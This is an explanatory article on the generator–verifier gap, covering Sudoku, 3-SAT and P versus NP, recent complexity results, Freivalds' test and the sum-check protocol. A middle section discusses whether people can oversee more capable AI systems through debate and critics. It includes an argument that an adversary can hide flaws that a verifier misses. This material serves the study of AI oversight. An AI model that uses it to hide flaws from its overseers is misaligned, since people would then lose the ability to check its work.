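# Generator–verifier gaps and when judging is easier than doing

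## What does it mean for checking to be easier than doing?

The generator–verifier gap is the difference between how hard it is to produce a right answer and how hard it is to judge whether an answer is right. The generator is the person, program or AI model that produces a candidate answer, and the verifier is the person, program or AI model that judges it. The gap is positive when judging takes less effort or fewer resources than producing, or is more accurate, and negative when judging is harder. Companies rely on a positive gap when they train AI models on automatically scored answers. Researchers who want people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves often rely on one too. The size of the gap varies widely from task to task.

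A Sudoku has a very large gap between the difficulty of solving it and the difficulty of checking it. There are 9^50, or roughly 5 × 10^47, ways to fill in a grid with fifty empty cells, and the solver must find the one that works. Anyone can check a finished grid by reading nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. Adding two 900-digit numbers has almost no gap, since the obvious way to check the total is to do the sum again. For the factual claims in an essay, the gap is often negative, meaning that checking is harder than writing. All three examples come from Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, which notes that checking every statement in an essay might take longer than writing it. Brandolini's law, an adage the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini coined in 2013, holds that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it. The factor of ten is rhetorical,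 but refuting a text does take more effort than writing it when the writer does not much care whether it is true.

Search accounts for most of the difference. As *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out, any verifier can serve as a generator by proposing candidates and testing them one at a time, so the gap lies in how much work that search takes. Addition involves no search, because each digit of the total follows from the digits above it. A careless essayist doesn't search either, but accepts the first plausible sentence. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) adds that generating gets easier as right answers become more common, and can become easier than checking. Someone asked to name a Dutch footballer can say "Johan Cruyff", while someone checking an unfamiliar name must look it up. But checking can still be easy when right answers are plentiful.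 If the task is to give an odd number, half of all whole numbers are right answers, and the last digit is enough to check any of them.

### Cost, skill and knowledge

"Easier" can mean that checking takes less time or money. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, Cook describes multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone else to recover them from the product. Multiplying a proposed pair to check it takes a split second, but finding the pair is practically impossible.

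It can also mean that checking needs less skill. Wei's example is a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build, but which any layperson can quickly see is working. The layperson can only check what a visitor sees, though, and not whether the site stores passwords safely. According to *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), it is also easy to find a neural network that can check a proof it is given but cannot solve problems with large search spaces, such as picking numbers from a list that add up to a given total.

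Checking may also need less knowledge than doing. Psychologists have long distinguished recalling a name from recognizing it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) apply this distinction to language models: a model may do better on "Is Paris the capital of France?" than on "What is the capital of France?" They trained eight open models on invented facts, for instance that a substance named Hoibalbali cures a disease named Blue Striped Axzazari. The models consistently learned to recognize facts before they could recall them, so for part of training a model could confirm a cure that it could not yet name.

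In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, a podcast interview from October 2024, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown used the capital of Bhutan as an example of a question where checking an answer is just as hard as giving one. That is true for people who have never heard of Thimphu and for people who know it well, but many others couldn't recall the name and would still recognize it at once.

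Davidson and colleagues call the recognition case a factual gap and the Sudoku case a computational one. They also describe an aesthetic gap, in which readers can see that Shakespeare's prose is brilliant without being able to explain why, let alone write it. Here the verifier has only a rough sense of quality, so choosing among drafts improves the result on average but does not guarantee that the chosen draft is good.

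Checking work can be easier than doing it in one sense and harder in another. Suppose an essay on the Congress of Vienna contains sixty factual claims. A diligent student with a good library could look up most of them without being able to write the essay, so most of the checking takes less skill than the writing. But at five minutes a claim, it takes five hours, quite possibly longer than the writing did. If the author invented half the claims, the student also needs more knowledge than the author had, or at least better access to it. The student may be unable to check a few claims at all, such as those about what the Austrian chancellor Metternich really intended. According to *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025), catching false claims of this sort takes "essentially the same expertise as generating the correct answer".

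### What the verifier has to go on

How hard it is to check an answer also depends on what comes with it. Sometimes the answer alone is enough, because the problem defines what counts as right. Kim's *rethinking verifiability* puts the problems that suit AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves candidate solutions step by step against an automatic score, in this group. One such problem asks for the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side length one. A checker can measure a proposed hexagon without knowing the smallest possible one.

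In other cases the generator also supplies a certificate, which is extra information that makes an answer quick to check. Proving that a very large number is prime takes a lot of computation, Cook notes, but whoever has done it can issue a certificate of primality that others can verify quickly. Some optimisation methods likewise produce certificates that their solution is the best one available, so a phone can confirm what a powerful computer found. Reasons in ordinary prose are less reliable. They may help the verifier find a faulty step quickly, or they may make a wrong answer more persuasive.

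A third possibility is that the checker has a reference answer, such as the key to a mathematics contest. Comparing a solution's final number with the key is trivial, but it doesn't check the reasoning. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues labelled solutions this way in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, and acknowledged that some solutions with flawed reasoning reach the right number and are labelled correct.

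Finally, checking may be easier because somebody has prepared a test. Wei says that reading another person's code closely enough to know that it works can take as long as writing it, in which case there is no gap. Suppose that writing a program takes an hour, reading someone else's version takes an hour, and writing a thorough set of tests takes three. Once the tests exist, each new version takes seconds to check, and by the fourth version the tests have saved time overall. This creates a gap, but somebody still had to write the tests, once for all the versions. If nobody knows the answer to a question, there may be nothing to prepare. Preparation can also help only partly. A list of famous Dutch footballers confirms the names on it, but a name missing from the list may still be a good answer.

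Tools can also widen the gap. *RLSR* (2025) describes doing this deliberately by letting the judge run code, for example to test every possibility by brute force, while the generator has to solve the problem by reasoning alone. This gap comes from unequal access to tools, so it may well shrink if the generator gets them too. Adding more judges helps less than adding new evidence. In the model in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, adding judges that share the same blind spot cannot bring errors below a certain level.

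Choosing among several answers is easier than judging whether a single answer is correct. Anyone who can verify an answer can check each option in a multiple-choice question and find the right one, but picking the best of four options doesn't establish that it is correct.

### Two ways for a verifier to be wrong

A verifier's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of right answers it rejects. For the France question, accepting "London" is a false acceptance and rejecting "Paris" is a false rejection.

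Many studies merge the two into accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct. When most answers are right, accuracy leaves out most of the useful information. Suppose two verifiers judge the same 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. Verifier A passes every answer without checking it, while Verifier B checks each one and makes some mistakes.

| | Right, passed | Right, failed | Wrong, passed | Wrong, failed | Accuracy |
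|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier A | 900 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90% |
| Verifier B | 810 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 90% |

Suppose two verifiers each judge 1,000 answers, 900 of which are right, and both score 90% accuracy. Verifier A accepts every answer, so its false acceptance rate is 100% and it is useless. Verifier B has a false acceptance rate of 10% and a false rejection rate of 10%, and 98.8% of the 820 answers it accepts are right.

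Davidson and colleagues propose subtracting from a verifier's accuracy the score it could get by always giving the more common verdict. Here that is 90 points, which correctly leaves Verifier A with zero but also leaves Verifier B with zero, even though B is useful as a filter. In their experiments, they report balanced accuracy, the average of a verifier's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones. This measure distinguishes the two verifiers, giving A 50% and B 90%. However, it treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which they rarely are. An engineer approving a bridge design would worry more about the ten wrong answers that were accepted, while a student taking an exam would worry more about the ninety right answers that were rejected.

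Both rates also depend on which answers the verifier sees. Davidson and colleagues point out that a verifier can reject "Banana" as the capital of France much more easily than it can reject "London". A low false acceptance rate on silly mistakes is therefore poor evidence that the verifier will catch plausible ones.

### Language models and the name of the gap

A language model can easily produce many answers to the same question. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). As Isola (2024) explains in an MIT lecture, the system then usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each draw changes the probabilities for later ones, so the answers can differ, some right and some wrong. In repeated sampling, a verifier picks one of them.

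Developers can also use the verifier's scores to train the model itself, in which case the scores are called rewards. *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, Liu's notes on a talk by Brown, describes one common method, in which the model answers the same question several times and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely relative to the weaker ones. Answers are compared only within a question because questions differ so much in difficulty. *o1 a technical primer* describes a simpler method, which trains the model only on the attempts that pass the check. The verifier may be another trained model or a set of automatic tests. Either way, accepting a bad answer does more damage during training because the model learns from it.

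Researchers in this area adopted the belief that checking is easier with little argument for it. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI had a model write 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem and a trained verifier choose among them. One reason they gave for this approach was that verification is "a simpler task than generation in general". People working on the supervision of AI had already borrowed a similar idea from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that a human judge a debate between two powerful AIs. Leike's *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023) discussed how to extend training on human feedback to harder tasks. The 2024 slides for *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, state that "It is easier to verify a solution than to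 find one", and offer this as motivation for supervising AI systems that surpass people.

The name is newer. Fighter's World, in *What Is the Generator‑Verifier Gap and Why It Matters for LLM Reasoning*, credits it to a talk Brown gave in 2024 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Brown did speak at a workshop there that December, but had already introduced the phrase in the October interview, saying "You might call it, like, a generator verifier gap". Other writers prefer "generation–verification gap". Wei, whose "verifier's law" links how easy it is to train an AI on a task to how easy the task is to check, uses the term "asymmetry of verification".

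Brown was still using the idea in 2026. In The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, Brown imagines a million monkeys at typewriters, one of which happens to type out merge sort, a fast method for putting a list in order. Anyone who ran it would easily notice that it sorted far faster than the older method, but knowing that merge sort puts every possible list in the right order takes a proof.

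## What does complexity theory say about finding, checking and ruling out?

In complexity theory, the conjecture that two classes of problems, P and NP, are different is an exact version of the idea that checking is easier than finding. A single puzzle, 3-SAT, is enough to explain most of the conjecture.

A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions, called clauses, on variables that can each be true or false. Each clause mentions at most three variables and holds if at least one of them has the value listed, as in "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The puzzle is to determine whether some setting of all the variables makes every clause hold. Such a setting is called a satisfying assignment, and a formula that has one is satisfiable.

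A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses has 2^100, or about 10^30, possible assignments, because each variable can take two values. A computer that tried a billion assignments a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Checking one assignment means looking up 1,200 values, three for each clause, which a person could do by hand in an afternoon.

*The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes one faster search, which Monien and Speckenmeyer published in 1985. It takes roughly 1.618^n steps for n variables instead of 2^n, which cuts the 40 trillion years to about 25,000. But each extra variable still multiplies the work of searching by 1.618, while adding only a little to the work of checking.

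### P, NP and coNP

Theorists count a problem as easy if some program solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that are easy in this sense.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. "Is this formula satisfiable?" belongs to NP, because a satisfying assignment is such a certificate. The definition doesn't require a certificate for "no". coNP is the class in which every "no" has such a certificate. "Is this formula impossible to satisfy?" belongs to coNP, because a satisfying assignment shows that the answer is no.

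Every question in P also belongs to NP and to coNP, since a program that quickly answers a question from scratch can ignore the certificate. The P versus NP problem is whether every question in NP is also in P, meaning that every question whose "yes" answers are easy to check is also easy to answer.

3-SAT is central to this problem because it is NP-complete. That means it belongs to NP and a program can quickly translate any other question in NP into a 3-SAT formula, which is satisfiable exactly when the answer to the original question is yes. Suppose someone wants to colour a map of 30 countries with three colours so that no neighbours match. They can use three variables for each country ("France is red", "France is green", "France is blue") and one clause requiring at least one of them to be true. For each shared border, three more clauses stop the neighbours from both being red, both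 green or both blue. With 70 borders, the formula has 90 variables and 240 clauses, and any satisfying assignment gives a colouring.

3-SAT can also be translated into map colouring, so a fast method for either problem would give a fast method for both. In his 2014 essay *The Scientific Case for P≠NP*, Aaronson puts the number of known NP-complete problems in the tens of thousands. They include airline scheduling, protein folding and winning at Super Mario Bros. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give polynomial-time algorithms for all the others.

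### Finding an answer and deciding whether one exists

P and NP are classes of yes-or-no questions, whereas a generator has to produce a solution. For 3-SAT this makes little difference. Suppose a program could decide whether any given formula is satisfiable. To find a satisfying assignment for the 100-variable formula, someone would first run the program on the whole formula. If it is satisfiable, they would set the first variable to true, simplify the clauses and run the program again. If the simplified formula is unsatisfiable, the first variable must be false. They would fix its value and repeat the process for each remaining variable, reaching a complete satisfying assignment after at most 101 runs. For every NP-complete problem, finding a solution is likewise no harder than deciding whether one exists, up to polynomial factors.

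Only some yes-or-no questions help with finding a solution, though. Computers can quickly tell that a 600-digit number is not prime, but the tests they use do not reveal its factors. The useful question is whether the number has a factor between 2 and some limit k. Anyone who could answer that quickly for any k could halve the range with each answer and find a factor in about 1,000 questions.

If P equalled NP, the gap between finding and checking would shrink to a polynomial factor for every problem in NP. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that people could then efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long.

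Nobody has proved whether P equals NP. Most theorists believe they differ, partly because so many people have looked for fast algorithms for NP-complete problems and failed. Aaronson's essay gives a better reason: P ≠ NP has survived many tests that could easily have refuted it. One involves set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a collection so that together they contain all n items. In 1979 Václav Chvátal showed that a simple, fast method never uses more than about ln(n) times the smallest possible number of sets. Later researchers showed that a fast algorithm guaranteeing even slightly less than ln(n), say 0.9 ln(n), would solve an NP-complete problem. If either result had been a little stronger, the two together would have proved that P = NP. The proofs are unrelated, yet both give the same threshold, and Aaronson notes that such near misses happen repeatedly.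 He puts the probability that P ≠ NP nearer 99% than 50%.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Aaronson also used these near misses to support a stronger claim, that 3-SAT takes exponential time. Impagliazzo and Paturi had proposed this in 1999 as the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It states that, for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest formulas with n variables. P ≠ NP rules out only polynomial-time algorithms for 3-SAT, so it could be true even if ETH were false.

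ETH is false. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that refutes it, along with a machine-checked proof, written in the formal language Lean so that a small program can check every step. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the company's algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Simpler proofs soon followed. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes one by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass that is 18 pages long and uses only elementary methods.

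Ignoring polynomial factors, the new running time is 2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n)), where C is a constant. To refute ETH, the number multiplying n in the exponent must fall towards zero as n grows. It does, but very slowly. With C = 1 and base-2 logarithms, the number is 0.97 for a million variables, 0.66 for 2^100 variables and 0.13 for 2^10,000.

Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains why Anthropic's algorithm is slow. It turns the formula into a network in which every two nodes share a string of bits and every node has a table of numbers. The number of satisfying assignments is then a sum over all possible strings. The algorithm avoids going through them all by rewriting the sum as a combination of simpler sums, merging groups of nodes and repeating the process on the merged network. Each extra level divides the exponent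 by about 1.4 but squares the number of nodes required. Ten levels divide the exponent by 32 but increase a requirement of 2 nodes to 2^1,024.

The OpenAI and Anthropic algorithms have no practical use, because they can beat older methods only on formulas too large for any computer to hold. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the settings in OpenAI's paper to calculate that the main version of its algorithm tries every assignment on formulas with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. A second version, in an appendix, does so on formulas with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms, so both versions are exhaustive search on any input a computer could hold. Anthropic's algorithm does little better. Majdoddin improved it and calculated that, for formulas with one clause per variable, the improved version overtakes the best older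 methods at about 2^420 clauses. For 3-SAT in general, the estimate is 2^(8.6 billion) variables. Majdoddin also proved that no algorithm built on the same pattern can win on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables, so better constants would not make the approach practical.

The refutation matters more for theory. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) lists the other consequences of ETH being false. Under the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed to solve k-SAT, the version of the puzzle with up to k variables in each clause, gets arbitrarily close to that of exhaustive search as k grows. That hypothesis is false too, because OpenAI's algorithm works for every fixed k. Hundreds of proven results also have the form "if ETH is true, this other problem takes at least this long". Those proofs are still valid, but they no longer give any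 reason to think that the other problems are hard.

Some of the other problems have turned out to be easier than ETH implied. *Cluster editing* asks whether adding or removing at most k links can split a network into separate groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time is less than exponential in k, which would be impossible if ETH were true. But the new 3-SAT algorithm doesn't help with many problems, because it is useful only when translating a problem into 3-SAT keeps the number of variables small. Fortnow notes that the known translations of the travelling salesman problem use far too many. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) identifies a similar obstacle in problems whose solution must be connected. The natural way to express connectedness as clauses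 takes about n log n variables, and the extra factor of log n is more than the new algorithm saves.

A slightly weaker hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990, may be able to replace ETH. For 3-SAT, it amounts to the claim that no algorithm runs in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms do not come close to refuting this. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) return to the hypothesis in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* and show that many of the old results still hold under it, with slightly smaller exponents.

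These results bear on how far to trust the evidence for P ≠ NP. In 2014 Aaronson asked how so many unrelated results could have failed to reveal a faster algorithm for 3-SAT if one existed. OpenAI and Anthropic have since found one, but the near misses in Aaronson's essay would have given running times such as 2^(n^(2/3)), a far bigger improvement. The near misses are still evidence that no algorithm is much faster than exponential, but they could not have revealed one that is only slightly faster. Other hardness conjectures were refuted by similarly small margins that month, as Gasarch recounts in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Gasarch adds a reason for believing P ≠ NP that those conjectures lacked, since a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would solve every problem in NP at once.

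### Ruling something out

A satisfying assignment for the 100-variable formula is 100 values long. If the formula has no satisfying assignment, a proof has to rule out all 10^30 assignments, and nobody knows a general way to write one that a verifier could check quickly. Whether such a way exists is the question of whether NP equals coNP. If P equals NP, then NP also equals coNP, because a program that quickly answers "yes" or "no" can just as quickly give the opposite answer. Most theorists expect NP and coNP to differ.

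Ruling out a solution can take far more space than writing one down, as a problem about right-angled triangles shows. The task is to colour each whole number from 1 to n red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. Each such triple gives two clauses, one preventing all red and one preventing all blue, so the problem is a 3-SAT formula. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that a colouring exists for every n up to 7,824 and for none beyond it. The colouring for 7,824 fits in less than a kilobyte, while the proof that none exists for 7,825 took up about 200 terabytes.

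Ruling something out doesn't always take this much work. If eight of a formula's clauses can't all be true together, pointing to those eight is enough to show that the formula can't be satisfied. A proof that a number is prime has to rule out every possible divisor, yet every prime has a short certificate that can be checked quickly. Both cases depend on special structure that a verifier can't count on finding.

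The same asymmetry appears outside mathematics whenever someone asks whether a piece of work contains mistakes. A flaw is often easy to confirm once found, but to be sure there are none, someone has to rule them out in every case. Suppose a machine has 100 switches and its maker claims that no combination of settings will jam it. If an engineer finds a combination that does, anyone can confirm it by setting the switches and watching. If the engineer tries a million combinations without a jam, nearly all of the roughly 10^30 remain untested, and being sure requires an argument about how the machine works. Similarly, one badly sorted list would show that Noam Brown's merge sort is wrong, but showing that it always works takes a proof.

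### When producing is easier than checking

For some tasks, checking is harder than generating, even in theory. Multiplying two 300-digit primes is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to tell from the 600-digit result alone whether it is the product of exactly two primes without factoring it.

Factoring is still hard, despite recent rumours. RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on keeping two such primes secret, and in late November 2026 many people believed that an AI company had found a fast way to recover them. The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation of a polynomial-time algorithm. The Anthropic paper behind some of the speculation concerned other forms of encryption, according to Ferreira's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026). Google published a faster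 proven method that month, but its running time still grows faster than any polynomial.

Computer programs give a more extreme example. Anyone can write a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops, such as a single line that prints "hello". But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose a program H could. Then we could write a program D that takes another program's text as input and uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text. D runs forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicted, so H is wrong about at least one program.

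John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, used the halting problem in 2022 to argue that people draw too much from P versus NP. NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check, so P ≠ NP would show only that some easily checked answers are hard to find. It would not imply anything about problems outside NP, where checking may be harder than finding.

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed having AIs debate in front of a human judge, replied that the intuition comes from everyday experience, not complexity theory. Reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing it, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and people can tell that software is useful to them without being able to write it. Christiano also thought the halting example showed that borderline cases can be hard to judge, which he found less worrying. Someone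 who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that is 6.000001 inches tall doesn't need better measuring equipment, because they can ask for a taller pile. Likewise, someone who asks for a program that halts and gets one whose behaviour is unclear can reject it.

Wentworth's first objection was that everyday experience is a biased sample. People delegate the kinds of work they can judge, because that work is easiest to buy and sell, so they see few cases in which checking is hard. The second was that sending back unclear work is safe only if work that looks clear really is clear, and an adversary would look for work that seems fine but isn't. Peer reviewers and fraud investigators have an easy job partly because nobody expects them to catch every error.

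Christiano accepted that an attacker has an advantage, since the attacker can hide one flaw anywhere and the defender has to look everywhere. But checking a correct claim that a program has a security hole may be quite easy, even when it is extremely hard to tell whether the program has one. If other AI systems look for flaws, people only need to check what they report. Christiano added that a meaningful chance of catching a bad answer may be enough when delegating work to AI.

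One commenter objected that confirming flaws one at a time never establishes that none are left. That is correct, but a good critic's failure to find a flaw can still be strong evidence that there isn't one. Suppose that 10% of programs have a serious flaw, that a critic finds the flaw in 90% of those, and that people check every report, so false alarms do no harm. If the critic finds nothing, the chance that the program is flawed drops from 10% to about 1%. With a critic that finds only 20% of flaws, it drops to about 8%. This calculation assumes that the critic's success rate stays the same for the programs that matter. An adversary who knows what the critic misses would write programs with those flaws, and then finding nothing would be very weak evidence. So the disagreement is largely about how well critics can find flaws that someone has tried to hide.

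Christiano also asked for a counterexample: a program with a security hole that is hard to recognize even after someone has pointed it out. He had looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves, and found that laypeople could quickly follow the trick once they had seen an explanation. Wentworth answered that the lack of counterexamples proves little, because a flaw that is hard to recognize when someone points it out is also hard to recognize as a counterexample. Wentworth also thought that juries often fail to follow a lawyer's correct objection.

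Christiano replied that the difficulty comes in degrees, which people can measure. They can look for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm, and they can try to construct hard cases. In software, they can settle a dispute by carrying out the attack. This is a good answer for software, where people eventually learn the truth. But Wentworth's doubt still stands for a claim that a policy will work well over thirty years, or that an argument in philosophy is sound, because there is no attack to run.

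### Requiring a proof

Several commenters thought that Wentworth's halting example left out the certificate, which a verifier in NP receives along with the answer. Wentworth's generator supplies only a program, with nothing to show that it halts. If the generator also had to supply a proof, the verifier could check it and reject any program whose proof was missing or too hard to follow. Similarly, someone who makes a number by multiplying two primes can supply the primes, and anyone can then check that both are prime and that their product is the number.

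Another commenter gave a mathematical reason why, under the right rules, checking can never be harder than generating. If the generator has a method for a yes-or-no problem that finds a proof whenever one exists, a verifier can ignore the proof and run the same method, which uses no more resources than generating did. This is the reverse of the point that a verifier can serve as a generator by testing candidates one by one. The argument requires the verifier to know the generator's method and have the same resources, which would not be true of a person judging a much more capable AI system.

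Requiring a proof makes the gap positive again because the generator now has to justify its answer, which makes an acceptable answer harder to produce. Someone who writes sixty plausible claims about the Congress of Vienna in an hour would need far longer to supply a reliable source for each. A bare answer is still as hard to check as before. The requirement lowers the false acceptance rate but raises the false rejection rate. For example, some programs halt but have no proof of halting that is short enough to read, so a strict verifier would reject true claims that they halt. How much that matters depends on whether answers with readable proofs are good enough for the job. A verifier who can question the generator, or check random parts of a long proof, can accept more correct answers.

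### What the theory leaves out

P and NP are defined by worst cases. If P ≠ NP, every fast program fails on some formulas, but perhaps not on any that people want to solve. The CDCL solvers that engineers use for SAT usually deal with a formula of 100 variables in well under a second, and Fortnow expects the algorithm that refuted ETH never to beat them. Finding proofs is also NP-complete, yet AI systems now find proofs of theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. In the *Optiland* post, Fortnow asks what, apart from breaking codes, anyone could do with P = NP that they can't already do. A generator can therefore be good at a problem that is intractable in theory, and the gap is then smaller in practice than the theory suggests.

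The theory also ignores polynomial factors, which can matter a great deal. The 3SUM problem is to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. A standard method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, or about 10^12 steps for a million numbers, while checking a proposed triple takes two additions. Both tasks count as easy because they take polynomial time, but finding the triple takes hundreds of billions of times more work. Much smaller factors are decisive for human verifiers. A manager who needs a day to check what an employee did in an hour has a serious problem, though complexity theory ignores a factor of about eight.

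Finally, the theory starts from a specification, an exact statement of what counts as a right answer. In 3-SAT, the clauses are the specification. Most work comes without one, so somebody has to write it and may leave something out. Suppose a school turns its timetable requirements into clauses, such as no teacher in two rooms at once and no class with two lessons in the same hour. One program finds a satisfying assignment, and another confirms that every clause holds. If nobody wrote a clause about travel, the timetable can still have a teacher finish a lesson at one site at ten o'clock and start another across town at the same time.

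## How can a weak verifier check work it could not do?

A verifier can check some answers without redoing the work or receiving a certificate, by asking questions the generator could not predict. The simplest example is matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers, and computing the product of two n × n matrices A and B in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications. Multiplying a matrix by a single list of n numbers takes only n².

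### Freivalds' test

In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds used this difference to check a claimed product C. The verifier flips a coin n times to make a list r of zeros and ones. It multiplies B by r, then multiplies A by the result, and separately multiplies C by r. If C is the true product, the two final lists are identical, so if they differ, C is wrong.

Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the generator's answer C has 51 in place of 50. With r = (0, 1), the verifier gets (22, 50) from A and B but (22, 51) from C, so it catches the error. The list (1, 1) also works. The lists (1, 0) and (0, 0) miss the error because they multiply the second column by 0, so the test catches this error half the time.

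A wrong product C passes one round with probability at most one half. Because C is wrong, AB − C has a non-zero entry d in some row and some column k. Multiplying that row by r gives d times the kth coin flip, plus a contribution from the other flips. If the other flips are held fixed, changing the kth flip from 0 to 1 changes the total by d, so at most one of the two values gives zero.

For n = 1,000, ordinary matrix multiplication takes a billion multiplications. One round of the test takes at most 3 million, a million for each of its three steps. Twenty rounds take at most 60 million, and a wrong product passes all of them with probability at most 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. The verifier can also draw the entries of r from the numbers 0 to 999,999. At most one of those million values can then hide the error, so a single round gives about the same assurance with at most 3 million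 multiplications.

Faster multiplication methods narrow the gap. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs about 282 million multiplications for matrices of size 1,024. Theorists compare such methods by their exponent, the power of n at which the work grows for very large matrices. The best known exponent was about 2.371 until October 2026, when OpenAI lowered it to 2.25, as Fortnow (2026) reported in *Open No More*. In November OpenAI proved that no method can do better, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

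In theory, multiplying takes about n^0.25 times as many operations as checking, a ratio that grows tenfold each time n grows 10,000-fold. At n = 1,000, n^2.25 is 5.6 million, fewer than the 60 million multiplications in twenty rounds of coin-flip checks. But the exponent leaves out constant factors, which can be enormous. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), OpenAI's October argument gives "no competitive finite matrix size".

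The saving depends on randomness. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products Have the Same Arithmetic Exponent*, proved that verifying a matrix product without randomness or error has the same exponent as computing it. The generator must also commit to C before r is revealed. If r were known in advance to be (1, 0), errors in the second column of C would go undetected.

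### Interactive proofs

Freivalds' verifier runs one test and does the arithmetic itself. In an interactive proof, the verifier questions the generator repeatedly. Theorists call this generator the prover and assume it has unlimited computing power and may lie.

Suppose a colour-blind person holds two balls that look identical to them, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the balls, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. If the balls differ in colour, the friend can always answer correctly. If they don't, the friend can only guess, and has about a one-in-a-million chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row. After twenty correct answers, the colour-blind person can therefore be confident that the colours differ, even though they still can't see the difference.

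An interactive proof must be complete and sound. Completeness means that when the claim is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier with high probability. Soundness means that when the claim is false, no prover can convince the verifier except with small probability. Completeness limits the false rejection rate, and soundness limits the false acceptance rate. Soundness is stricter than a low false acceptance rate measured on a sample, because it must hold for every false claim, including one chosen by a dishonest prover, and for every way of defending it.

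### The sum-check protocol

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised sum-check, one of the most important interactive proofs, around 1990. It lets a verifier check the sum of an enormous number of terms without adding them up. For example, a verifier can use it to check a claimed count of the assignments that satisfy a formula.

We can turn the formula "(x or y) and (z or not y)" into arithmetic by writing 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression x + y − xy equals 1 when "x or y" holds and 0 when it doesn't. The expression 1 − y + yz does the same for "z or not y". Their product, g(x, y, z) = (x + y − xy)(1 − y + yz), is 1 for each satisfying assignment and 0 for every other assignment. Adding up g over all eight assignments gives the number of satisfying ones, which the prover correctly claims is 4.

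The verifier asks the prover to add up g over the values of y and z while leaving x as an unknown. The answer is a polynomial in x, here 2x + 1. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 1 and 3, add up to 4. Then it picks a random number for x, say 5. The number 5 is neither true nor false, but g is a polynomial, so it has a value there. Since 2 × 5 + 1 = 11, the prover is committed to a smaller claim, that g(5, y, z) adds up to 11 over the four values of y and z. The verifier handles y and then z in the same way.

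| Variable | Prover sends | Verifier adds the values at 0 and 1 | Random number | New claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2x + 1 | 1 + 3 = 4 | x = 5 | 11 |
| y | 4y² − 13y + 10 | 10 + 1 = 11 | y = 3 | 7 |
| z | 14 − 21z | 14 − 7 = 7 | z = 2 | −28 |

No unknowns are left, so the verifier works out g(5, 3, 2) from the formula. It is (5 + 3 − 15) × (1 − 3 + 6) = −28, which matches.

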